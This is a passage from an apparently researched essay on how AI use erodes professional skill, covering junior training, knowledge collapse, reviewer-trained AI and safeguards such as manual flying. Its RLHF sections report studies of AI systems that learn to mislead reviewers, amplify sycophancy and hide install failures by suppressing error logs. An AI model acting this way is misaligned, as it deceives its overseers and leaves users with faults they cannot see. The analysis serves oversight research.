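| Juniors' average skill | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Years of unaided practice to make an average junior a senior | 4.9 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Output lost for lack of seniors | 0% | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| The same in 2050 | – | 9.1% | 4.7% |

Giving juniors hard work raises the firm's costs in 2035 but lowers them in 2050. A manager who plans only three years ahead would not choose it, for the same reasons Caosun and Aral give in the case of a single worker.

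By the paper's own figures, nearly all the damage to juniors' training comes from juniors who delegate work that they still have. The paper puts most emphasis on what it calls ladder inversion. Juniors used to start with easy work and move up to the hard cases, but if AI does all the easy work, they can learn only on the hardest cases, where they make the most mistakes. This effect is small in the paper's figures, because juniors would still qualify at 98 per cent of the old rate in 2035 if they handed nothing to AI.

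The formula for qualifying also conflicts with the paper's reasoning that juniors become seniors only by practising on uncovered work. In the main simulation, juniors do no uncovered work in either 2022 or 2035, so by that reasoning the firm could not have produced seniors even before AI. The formula instead counts juniors' practice on easy work, and scales it down as AI covers more.

The formula also gives juniors no credit for work they do with AI. The paper leaves open the possibility that a junior who uses the tool and has to answer for its mistakes might learn exactly where it fails, which a reviewer needs to know. But she learns this only if she hears about the mistakes, and if a senior signs off the work, complaints go to the senior.

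Nobody has measured how fast AI takes over work that needs judgement, or how much of that work is specific to one firm. The years in the simulation are therefore not a forecast, but the delay between cause and effect is plausible. The simulated firm runs short of senior staff only in 2032, after a decade of shrinking wage bills and no loss of output.

### Entry-level hiring

The expected fall in junior jobs may already have begun. *The Capability Transfer* cites American payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) on workers aged 22 to 25. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of these workers was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

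Firms that adopted generative AI also cut junior employment by 9 to 10 per cent within six quarters, mostly by hiring less, according to Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), cited in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Both studies are stronger evidence than the general rise in youth unemployment, because they compare occupations or firms that differ in their exposure to AI.

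The decline in entry-level hiring has other possible explanations. The European Central Bank attributes the weak job market for young people in the euro area mainly to a cooling economy, and the OECD says that the role of language models "appears to be limited". Firms that adopt AI early may also have hired too many juniors before. Not every employer is cutting entry-level jobs. IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff.

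Xu and colleagues add that the effect depends on how a firm uses AI. In their model, a firm that lets AI do the juniors' tasks hires fewer juniors and requires them to know more, because they have to validate its output, whereas a firm that uses AI to extend what juniors can do lowers its requirements. In all the arrangements they study, a firm needs more experts per junior as AI improves, then fewer as it improves further. Demand for experienced reviewers could therefore rise while firms are training fewer of them.

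Hiring figures, however, show only part of the threat to the supply of future reviewers. If a profession hired 19 per cent fewer juniors and trained them as before, it would produce about 19 per cent fewer experts. The formula in *The Capability Transfer* implies 57 per cent fewer experts if hiring stayed the same but juniors handed 57 per cent of their work to AI. Payroll data cannot show this second loss, because they don't record what juniors do without AI.

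### How shared knowledge could collapse

Even a profession with plenty of juniors depends on knowledge that earlier members worked out and shared. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to that knowledge when AI gives good personal advice. Individuals in the model don't forget anything, but each generation makes its decisions and is replaced by the next, which inherits only the shared knowledge.

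A good decision requires both general and context-specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works and what is particular about her patient. She investigates mainly to help that patient, but she also learns a little about the disease. What she learns adds to what all doctors know, although she gains almost nothing from sharing it. When an AI gives her information about her patient directly, she investigates less, and the profession learns less about the disease.

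Let X be the precision of shared knowledge, where higher precision means smaller errors. If n people pool what they learn and each makes an effort z, then in simplified form

1/X(next) = 1/(X + nz) + v

The term nz is the new knowledge, and v measures how much the world changes between generations. Depreciation here means that old knowledge becomes outdated, as when a new disease appears. Each person chooses the effort

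z = [G(X) × g]^ε

G(X) is the chance that shared knowledge gives a person the right general answer. The term g is how much a little more effort improves her chance of getting the particulars right, and it falls as the AI's advice improves. The reward for effort rises with both G(X) and g, and the elasticity ε measures how strongly effort responds to that reward. People therefore make more effort when there is more shared knowledge, and less when the AI's personal advice is better.

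Collapse requires an elasticity ε above 4. When shared knowledge X is close to zero, the effort needed to keep it constant is proportional to X². G(X) shrinks with the square root of X, so people's actual effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, that exponent is above 2, so actual effort falls faster than required effort as X declines, and a society with very little shared knowledge loses the rest.

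The table shows the long-run result of these equations for a society that starts with plenty of shared knowledge. The elasticity is 5, v is 0.25 and a million people pool their knowledge. The other values are set so that people get the particulars right 68 per cent of the time without AI.

| Precision of the AI's advice | Particulars right | General part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 68% | 95% | 65% |
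| 0.5 | 78% | 95% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 92% | 77% |
| 1.25 | 87% | 84% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 61% | 54% |
| 1.6 | 89% | 0% | 0% |

Decisions are best when the AI's advice has a precision of about 0.9. Beyond that, the harm that more precise advice does to shared knowledge outweighs its direct benefit, and at about 1.52 the high-knowledge state disappears. An AI just below that threshold is already dangerous, because a smaller shock can push society out of the high-knowledge state. At a precision of 0.9, shared knowledge recovers from a shock as long as it still gives the right general answer more than about 4 per cent of the time, but at 1.5 it must do so more than 40 per cent of the time.

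When the elasticity is below 4, there is no tipping point and knowledge recovers from any level above zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on what people know without advice, that some finite accuracy is still best and that welfare approaches zero as the advice becomes perfect. In either case, a regulator who knew the best accuracy could improve welfare by deliberately making the advice less accurate. If knowledge had already run down, she would first have to withhold the advice until it recovered. Better pooling of what people learn always helps, but it does little to offset improvements in AI. With an elasticity of 5 and a very large population, about twelve times as many people must share what they learn for society to tolerate each extra unit of precision.

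### What the collapse depends on

An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption, because it means that people cut their effort by more than a third when the reward for effort falls by 10 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity, and they note that it is probably lower in professions with compulsory training, such as medicine, because everyone has to learn a minimum.

The model also assumes that knowing the particulars is worthless without general knowledge, so success falls to zero in the last row of the table even though the AI is right about 89 per cent of patients' particulars. It further assumes that the AI supplies no general knowledge, which fits poorly with language models that explain diseases as readily as they assess a patient. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this last assumption in two ways. If better AI also helps people pool their knowledge, general knowledge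 still declines as the advice improves, provided that the pooling does not improve too fast. If AI produces new general knowledge by itself, as it can in games or formal proofs, where a computer can check the answer, general knowledge settles at a low level instead of zero.

Collapse also requires that people learn about the general and the particular through the same effort. The more easily they can separate the two, the harder it is for knowledge to collapse. In all these versions, general knowledge is a by-product, and nobody is paid to produce it. In practice, universities, medical researchers and legal publishers are paid to produce it, and their work does not stop when a doctor investigates fewer patients. They depend on practitioners for cases and data, so the by-product still matters, but a model that included paid research would probably be much less prone to collapse.

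The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to *The Capability Transfer*, the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. A programmer who asks an AI solves her own problem but leaves no answer for others to find, much as the model describes. However, the decline began before language models, and many of the missing questions may already have been answered on the site. The count shows that programmers stopped sharing knowledge in one place. To show that their shared knowledge has shrunk, researchers would need evidence that programmers now solve new problems, such as faults in a recently released library, later or less often than they used to.

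## When the reviewers' verdicts also train the AI

In most models of skill loss, the AI's quality is either given or improves by itself. But developers also train AI systems on people's judgements of earlier output. If those people become worse at judging, the AI may become worse too, or improve only in ways they can see.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, or mark single outputs as good or bad. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict these verdicts, and then adjusts the AI so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model. The AI learns to produce what people approve of, which matches what is correct only if people can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

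Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if developers count tired reviewers' approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These would make careful review even less likely. They call this a potential loop and do not measure it.

### Random mistakes

Suppose a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve a certain kind of draft with probability q. The actual reviewer gives the wrong verdict in a share η of cases, at random. She approves a draft either because it deserved approval and she judged it correctly, or because it didn't and she made a mistake:

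Pr(approve) = (1−η)q + η(1−q) = η + (1−2η)q

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) includes this derivation. For two kinds of draft, A and B, the η at the front cancels out:

Pr(approve A) − Pr(approve B) = (1−2η) × (q for A − q for B)

The gap between them shrinks, but its direction stays the same as long as η is below one half. If perfect reviewers would approve 60 per cent of drafts in one style and 40 per cent in another, the formula gives:

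| Verdicts that are wrong at random | Gap in approval | Verdicts needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | Baseline |
| 10% | 16 points | 1.6 times as many |
| 25% | 10 points | 4 times as many |
| 40% | 4 points | About 25 times as many |
| 50% | 0 points | No number is enough |

More data can therefore make up for random mistakes. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) gives a guarantee of this kind for pairwise comparisons at any η below one half. The guarantee requires a symmetric loss, a training formula in which the penalties for a verdict and its opposite always add up to the same amount.

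Experiments consistently show that reward models tolerate a lot of noise, but accuracy, the usual measure of their quality, doesn't capture all the damage. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy hardly changed until 30 to 40 per cent of the verdicts were reversed, although the models became less confident. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that the gap in scores between better and worse responses halved when 16 per cent of verdicts were reversed for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. With 10 per cent reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably overlook. With half reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 responses worked no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's score for the chosen response still rose with the number of responses.

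A reviewer who is losing skill probably makes most of her mistakes on difficult cases. When Wu reversed the verdicts on the 30 per cent of pairs hardest to tell apart, the signal nearly disappeared, while reversing the easiest 30 per cent left it largely intact. But this exaggerates the effect of lost skill, because reversing every hard verdict trains the AI towards the wrong answer, whereas a reviewer who can no longer judge hard cases would guess, and her guesses would not train it in either direction.

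*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested random labels, which are closer to guessing. On a benchmark where chance is about 0.5, reward models scored 0.80 when a quarter of their labels were random, 0.76 when half were and 0.53 when all were. Scores fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions than on safety questions.

Verdicts may already be noisy before anyone loses skill. The 50 people in Wu's study agreed with the existing labels on only 56 per cent of pairs. If every pair had a right answer and both sets of verdicts had independent mistakes at the same rate, about a third of each set would be wrong. Some disagreement must reflect taste, so the actual error rate is lower, but many of the preferences seem weak. When Wu secretly presented people with the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice, they failed to notice the swap in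 91 per cent of 200 trials.

### Errors that reviewers overlook

More data doesn't help if reviewers consistently miss the same kind of error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies the frequency of each output by

exp(β × score)

and then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1. A larger β means that the developer optimises harder for the score.

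Suppose 90 per cent of an AI's contracts are sound, 5 per cent contain a visible error such as a wrong date, and 5 per cent lack a necessary clause. Each draft's score is its chance of approval, and reviewers approve every sound draft. They catch 90 per cent of the visible errors, which almost disappear after training. The share of contracts with a missing clause depends on how reviewers treat omissions:

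| How reviewers treat omissions | Score | Before training | After training (β = 5) | After harder training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 80% | 0.2 | 5% | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
| Catch 20% | 0.8 | 5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Catch none | 1.0 | 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Catch none and slightly prefer the shorter drafts | 1.1 | 5% | 8.4% | 13.1% |

Even poor reviewers make omissions rarer, though more slowly than good reviewers do. Omissions become more common when drafts that leave things out score higher than sound ones, perhaps because they are shorter and easier to read. Training harder on those scores then makes the problem worse.

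Training the AI on the reviewers' verdicts can also make the reviewers look less effective when their skill has not changed. Reviewers who catch 20 per cent of omissions catch 55 per cent of all errors before training but, with β = 5, only 22 per cent afterwards. Training has removed the errors they were good at finding, so almost every remaining error is an omission.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when it tends to occur in outputs with a higher value of exp(β × score). They tested a simpler version of this condition on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. For each question, they scored 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Selecting the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy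 more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

This bias need not come from lost skill, since a rater may simply find agreement more pleasant. But Shapira and colleagues suspect that it is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because she may hold the mistaken belief that the answer supports. They have not tested this idea, but it would apply to someone who supervises her own AI agent.

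### When the error log improves and the AI does not

Weak review also distorts the records that firms and developers use to judge an AI. A log contains only the errors that reviewers catch, a share e × d of all outputs. The rest, e × (1−d), pass unnoticed. For 1,000 contracts from an AI with a true error rate of 5 per cent:

| | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with an error | 50 | 50 |
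| Errors in the log | 40 (4%) | 10 (1%) |
| Errors that reach clients | 10 (1%) | 40 (4%) |

The logged error rate falls by three quarters although the AI has not changed, while four times as many errors reach clients. Even a worse AI can appear to be an improvement. Suppose a new version makes errors in 8 per cent of contracts and reviewers now catch 30 per cent of them. The logged error rate is then 2.4 per cent, down from 4, but 5.6 per cent of contracts go out with an error, up from 1 per cent. A developer who chose between versions by their logged errors would keep the worse one.

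The log can also increase reliance. If people in Huang and Vishnoi's model take the AI's average penalty for mistakes from the log, a fall in that penalty from 4 to 1 per cent raises the AI's apparent capability from 0.8 to 0.9. Overrating the AI enlarges the low-skill basin, so the lawyer is tempted to hand over more work at a time when the amount she can safely hand over has fallen.

An AI that has learned to please may increase reliance in another way. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic answers made users trust the AI more, prefer it more and depend on it more.

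### AI that became more convincing without becoming more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch. They used two small, older language models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

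| Task and source of the training scores | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests imitating human checks | 14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

Training hardly increased the number of correct answers. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of errors that reviewers caught fell from between 53 and 70 per cent to between 30 and 52 per cent. Lost skill or effort can't explain this, because the same group judged both versions and spent at least as long on the trained one. The trained models produced more convincing false evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and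 some passed every test the reviewers wrote.

The experiment shows that training can exploit the limits of competent reviewers who have little time. It doesn't show that less skilled reviewers would produce a worse AI, because Wen and colleagues did not vary skill. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model on verdicts from reviewers with different levels of skill, then have experts with unlimited time judge the results.

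Later work found similar effects with other measures. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On a marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the problem in a widely used product, an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was so sycophantic that it encouraged a user who claimed to be God.

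### Reviewers who see only part of the work

The people in Wen and colleagues' study could at least read the whole output. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what an AI did and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. In one of their examples, an AI agent is asked to install software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log may mean it hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

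Suppose a failure that the rater sees costs 5 points and a hidden one really costs 10, because the user discovers it later. On seeing an empty log, she thinks there is a probability p that it conceals a failure, so she deducts 10p points. Hiding failures gets a better score than showing them whenever

10p < 5

or p is below 50 per cent. An experienced administrator might expect a message and be suspicious when there is none. Someone who has forgotten what a normal log looks like might set p at 10 per cent, and training on her verdicts would then teach the agent to hide failures.

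Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning the rater overestimates the AI's work more than she would if the AI behaved in the best way. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the AI wastes effort proving it did well. In their example, a rater who distrusts short logs teaches the agent to produce long ones that she would rather not read. Making reviewers more suspicious therefore has a drawback too.

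They prove that if an AI's behaviour gets the best possible scores from raters but isn't actually the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with behaviour that is actually the best but scores lower. The proof assumes that feedback is unlimited and that a given course of events always looks the same to the rater. She can have any fixed beliefs about what she can't see, so the proof also covers a rater whose beliefs are poor because she has lost skill, but it doesn't describe how those beliefs change as she loses practice.

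A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could correct for some of this, and doing so led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. But in the installation example, successful installations look the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can't tell from her verdicts that she would object to the suppression.

### People who pick up the AI's bias

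*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports how a bias passed from people to an AI and then to other people. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sad, but people chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time. New participants then judged each group, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Their initial judgements averaged 56 per cent "sad", up from 50 per cent before they worked with the program, and reached 61 per cent by the end.

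The bias did not grow when people learned from other people's answers rather than from an AI's. It does not have to grow with an AI either, because people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate one.

Glickman and Sharot also showed that noise and bias do more harm together. When they trained the program on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced the bias without enlarging it. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time. The earlier formula explains why. Suppose labels are wrong at random in a share η of cases and also lean towards "sad" by b. A happy group then gets the label "sad" with probability η + b. A program that always chooses the likelier label gets happy groups wrong once

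η + b > ½

With a bias of 3 points, this happens when η exceeds 47 per cent. The original participants were wrong 37 per cent of the time on average, but presumably more often on nearly balanced groups, so a small bias could decide many of those. As reviewers make more random mistakes, a small shared preference for fluent or short drafts can therefore decide more of what the AI learns.

The experiment left out the last step of the loop, which is retraining the program on the judgements of people it had influenced. Participants also made quick judgements about faces, with little chance to learn the right answers. A lawyer who can look up the law is better protected against adopting an AI's tendencies.

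### Models in which both the reviewer and the AI change

Few models let a reviewer's skill and an AI's quality affect each other. Huang and Vishnoi come closest, with one variant in which the AI improves over time and another in which it works better for skilled users, but people's verdicts don't train the AI in either. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) jointly improves AI agents and the AI systems that evaluate them, but it has no human reviewer.

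In a complete model, the reviewers' detection rate for each kind of error would rise with practice and fall without it. Each round of training would change how often the AI makes each kind of error, depending on the recorded verdicts. Reliance would depend on the errors people notice instead of the true error rate. The modeller would also have to specify how much of the training depends on these reviewers. A law firm's approvals may never reach the developer, and Mitchell and colleagues point to a shift towards feedback from AI systems.

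An invented example with one kind of error shows how such a loop might behave. The lawyer who stops reading drafts when the AI's error rate falls below 0.625 per cent catches 80 per cent of errors while she reads, and the developer retrains the AI on her verdicts with β = 1 in each round. The error rate falls from 5 per cent to 2.3, then 1.1, then 0.5. She then stops reading and approves everything. Her verdicts no longer distinguish sound drafts from faulty ones, so further training on them can't reduce errors.

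Her detection rate then falls to 20 per cent, and she won't find reading worthwhile again until the error rate exceeds 2.5 per cent. If the developer also trains the AI to write shorter drafts, and this makes it omit more clauses, errors can become five times as common before her verdicts begin to counteract them.

The feedback can also help, because an AI that makes more errors can get people to start reading again, which restores their skill and improves the next round of training. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to test the same reviewers repeatedly without AI and have independent experts measure the true error rate of each version of the AI.

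### Training signals that do not depend on reviewers

Developers can also train on automatic tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Programs had to pass a full set of tests, about 34 per problem, instead of just the two simplest. Existing tests don't get worse when reviewers lose skill, but people need skill to write good ones, and if the tests leave out something important, an AI can learn to pass them without doing the job.

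Mathematical proofs are safer, because a program can check every step, but someone still has to check that the theorem is the one she wanted. Shapira and colleagues note that when tests or proof checkers reward the wrong behaviour, the fault lies in how people specified the goal. Training with such checks is much harder for contracts, because nobody can write a test for every protection a client might need.

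Outcomes after approval can also be used to train the AI. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, recommend using products' performance after launch to train AI systems that screen product ideas, because an AI trained on a panel's past decisions copies and spreads the panel's biases. A law firm would get little such evidence, and get it slowly. If one missing clause in 200 ever leads to a dispute, 400 faulty contracts produce two disputes, perhaps years later. The firm also never learns what would have happened with the drafts it rejected.

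AI critics can speed up feedback by pointing out possible faults for a person to judge, or by judging the work themselves, but their reliability varies. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* reports that only the best of its AI code reviewers rejected most of the faulty changes. An AI reviewer of research papers accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Further training against papers that earlier reviewers had wrongly accepted made the rates similar, but left the reviewer less accurate overall. AI judges can also change their verdicts under pressure. When Wu applied explicit social pressure to 13 language models to abandon a choice they had just made, they did so in a median of 91 per cent of cases.

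## Required manual practice and other safeguards

Automatic tests may keep an AI accurate, but they don't help a lawyer who has forgotten how to draft contracts. The simplest remedy is to require her to draft some without AI. This takes time every year, and whether it is worthwhile depends largely on what happens when the AI fails.

### Practice as insurance

A firm can treat unaided practice as an insurance premium. It pays every year, and the practice pays out when the AI fails, perhaps because the supplier withdraws it or because a change in the law makes its drafts unreliable. Practice is worth its cost when

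p × L × r > C

Here p is the chance of such a failure in a given year, L is how much more the failure would cost a team with no skill than a fully skilled one, r is the share of full skill that practice preserves, and C is the yearly cost of practice.

Suppose a law firm's staff draft 1,250 contracts a year, 40 per cent of them by hand. If each of those 500 contracts takes $600 more of the lawyers' time than an AI-drafted one, practice costs $300,000 a year. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people who do 40 per cent of their work unaided end with a skill of 0.53. If the AI fails once in ten years, practice breaks even when L is

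300,000 / (0.1 × 0.53) = $5.7 million

This sum credits practice with all the skill the team has. The simulated people kept a skill of 0.16 with no required practice, so the practice itself added only 0.37, and the break-even loss rises to $8.1 million. With the same cost per contract, smaller programmes give:

| Work done by hand | Yearly cost | Skill in the simulation | Skill added by practice | Break-even loss |
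|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $75,000 | 0.22 | 0.06 | $12.7 million |
| 20% | $150,000 | 0.31 | 0.15 | $10.3 million |
| 30% | $225,000 | 0.42 | 0.26 | $8.7 million |
| 40% | $300,000 | 0.53 | 0.37 | $8.1 million |

A little practice adds the least skill per unit of work here, because the first tenth of the work adds only about half as much skill as the fourth tenth. The rule also assumes that a team with half the skill avoids half the loss, but it may avoid more or less than that.

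Unlike ordinary insurance, manual practice might save the firm money even in a year without an outage. The AI drafts the firm's other 750 contracts. If 1 per cent of them contain an error and practice raises the lawyers' detection rate by 20 percentage points, they catch 1.5 more errors a year. At $200,000 per missed error, that covers the full $300,000 cost of practice. Nobody has measured how much drafting by hand improves a reviewer's detection rate, so this saving is a guess, but it could easily be larger than the saving from being prepared for an outage.

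Required practice takes time that staff could spend learning something else. Park and colleagues simulated people who had two skills and spent all the time that AI saved them on the first working on the second. Their total skill ended slightly above the baseline when the AI was good only at the first skill, but not when it was good at both.

### What one day a week would preserve

Park and colleagues suggest one day a week without AI, which means doing 20 per cent of the work by hand. The models disagree widely about how much skill this would preserve. In Caosun and Aral's model, skill settles at the share of work a person does unaided, so she would keep 0.20. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, use the same balance of practice and disuse but let people forget faster or slower than they learn. Park and colleagues also make learning depend on existing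 skill. If people always hand over the other 80 per cent, the equations give:

| Forgetting ratio (f) | Huang and Vishnoi | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.31 | 0.45 | Almost 0 |
| 1 (as in Caosun and Aral) | 0.20 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.11 | Almost 0 |

The ratio of 0.15 is a rough figure from meta-analyses of skill decay, and 0.31 comes from Park and colleagues' fit to school mathematics scores. Under their learning rule, people keep more than a trace of skill only if they do more than f/(1+f) of the work themselves, where f is this ratio. At a ratio of 0.31, the threshold is about 24 per cent, so a 20 per cent rule would preserve almost no skill, while a 30 per cent rule would preserve a skill of 0.28. A regulator who picked a round number without measuring forgetting could set the requirement too low.

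The ratio also affects who should practise. Instead of giving every lawyer one unaided day a week, a firm could have a fifth of its lawyers draft everything by hand. They would keep their full skill and the others would keep none, so the average would be 0.20 whatever the ratio. In Huang and Vishnoi's equation, that average is higher than under shared practice if people forget faster than they learn, and lower if they learn faster. The specialists could take over in an outage, but their practice would not help the other four fifths to review.

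If people choose how much of the remaining work to hand over, a practice rule can remove the low-skill trap as well as slow their decline. With a ratio of 0.1, a lawyer who never hands over more than 80 per cent of her work eventually reaches a skill of at least 0.71. If the AI's capability is 0.6, she will overtake it, take work back and end with full skill. But if its capability is 0.9, she never overtakes it and keeps handing over as much as the rule allows.

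Park and colleagues' summary makes the 20 per cent rule sound much more effective than their results do. They write that it preserves 92 per cent more capability, but that is relative to a simulated baseline of 0.159, which already includes some forced practice because the AI fails in 5 per cent of steps. With the rule, the simulated people's skill fell from about 0.8 to 0.305, a loss of more than 60 per cent. This contradicts the introduction's claim that such a rule would preserve "the majority of human capability". Skill ended above 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues mark as resilient, only with 40 per cent practice.

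In the simulation, AI failures act as unplanned practice, so people kept more skill when the AI failed more often. When Park and colleagues varied the forgetting rate and the range of tasks the AI could do, failures in a fifth of steps multiplied the skill people kept by between 1.2 and 11. The largest multiples occur where people would otherwise have kept very little skill, so the absolute gains can be small. Park and colleagues conclude that a perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable. That follows from their equations, but it is a better argument for scheduled practice than for unreliable AI, because a firm can schedule practice for a quiet day, while an AI failure could come at a busy time.

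### Manual flying since 2013

Airlines have tried this remedy the longest. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert the US aviation regulator issued that January, encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills* reports that the regulator had found an increase in manual handling errors and feared that pilots were becoming slower to recover an aircraft from trouble. The European regulator issued similar advice three months later in EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013).

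The advice has since become more detailed. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that a second US alert recommended that airlines encourage manual flying in training and everyday operations, and let crews decide when to do it by weighing the risks. In a later alert, the FAA (2022) asked airlines to include the alert's content in operating policy and reinforce it in proficiency checks. The latest European version, EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), still states that its recommendations are not mandatory.

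The World Economic Forum piece on oversight says pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot", but this is required only in the simulator. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots there to fly an instrument departure and arrival by hand and to handle false airspeed readings, a fault that most of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested failed to handle. On ordinary flights, the alerts and bulletins only encourage manual flying.

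The advice also only partly fits the evidence. NBAA (2013), an association for business aviation, describes the first alert as recommending manual flying in "low-workload conditions", including parts of the cruise. This protects passengers, but the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had the most trouble when they abandoned a landing or had to navigate. A pilot can fly by hand in quiet conditions while the computer works out the route. The pilots in the study noticed nearly every fault, and a single test could not show how quickly any skill had eroded, yet an FAA text on manual flying cites the study as showing that navigation and "failure recognition" erode quickly without practice.

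In January 2016, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation concluded that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, and had not ensured that airlines emphasized it enough in training. The FAA later drew up a 20-minute questionnaire for 324 respondents about what operators had done in response to the 2017 alert. The answers could show which policies airlines adopted, but not whether those policies improved pilots' flying. No published audit seems to have tested pilots before and after an airline introduced such a policy, so after thirteen years of guidance there is still very little evidence of its effect.

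### Short returns to manual control

A return to manual work can also make people monitor automation more closely. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used a flight simulation in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks. For the first 40 minutes, everyone missed most of the automation's failures. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation took over again. In the remaining 40 minutes, they caught significantly more failures than people whose display had stayed automated throughout.

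Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a decayed skill, and these participants had not had time to lose one, so the break must have changed how they divided their attention or reminded them what a fault looked like. It worked about as well when the researchers gave it only to people who had been monitoring badly, so a firm might not have to interrupt everyone. A lawyer might benefit similarly from drafting one contract by hand halfway through a morning of reviews. However, the experiment lasted only an hour and a half, so it cannot show whether the benefit would last once the breaks became routine.

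### Planted threats at airports

Airport security staff already work with planted errors. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who press the alarm button learn immediately that the threat was artificial, and those who miss it learn that they missed it. The system measures how well screeners detect threats, gives them practice and makes threats seem less rare during ordinary work.

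Good results on planted images do not guarantee good security. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners there had worked with planted images for years. Those tests also covered body scanners and searches by hand, so they are weak evidence about X-ray reading alone. But they show why an organisation needs occasional tests that imitate the whole threat as well as frequent ones that are easy to administer.

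If a law firm planted an omission in a contract, the clause would stay missing until somebody restored it, whereas the image of a gun projected onto an airport screening monitor disappears. The firm would therefore need to keep a reliable list of its planted errors and check each contract against that list before sending it out.

### Letting reliance rise slowly

A firm could also control how quickly people hand over more work to the AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, slower changes in reliance help people who are worse than the AI but harm those who are better. Huang and Vishnoi therefore try a rule under which reliance falls twice as fast when a person's own work proves better. This rule enlarges the range of starting points that lead to high skill, but only for people who already outperform the AI.

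The two measures complement each other, so the best policy in this model lets reliance rise slowly and fall quickly. A firm might let a new lawyer raise the AI's share of her drafting by at most five percentage points a quarter, and take work back from the AI whenever she likes.

Huang and Vishnoi also add a fixed cost λ to each delegated task, which could be as simple as a form to fill in. She then behaves as if the AI had a lower capability Â, given by

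(1−Â)² = (1−A)² + λ

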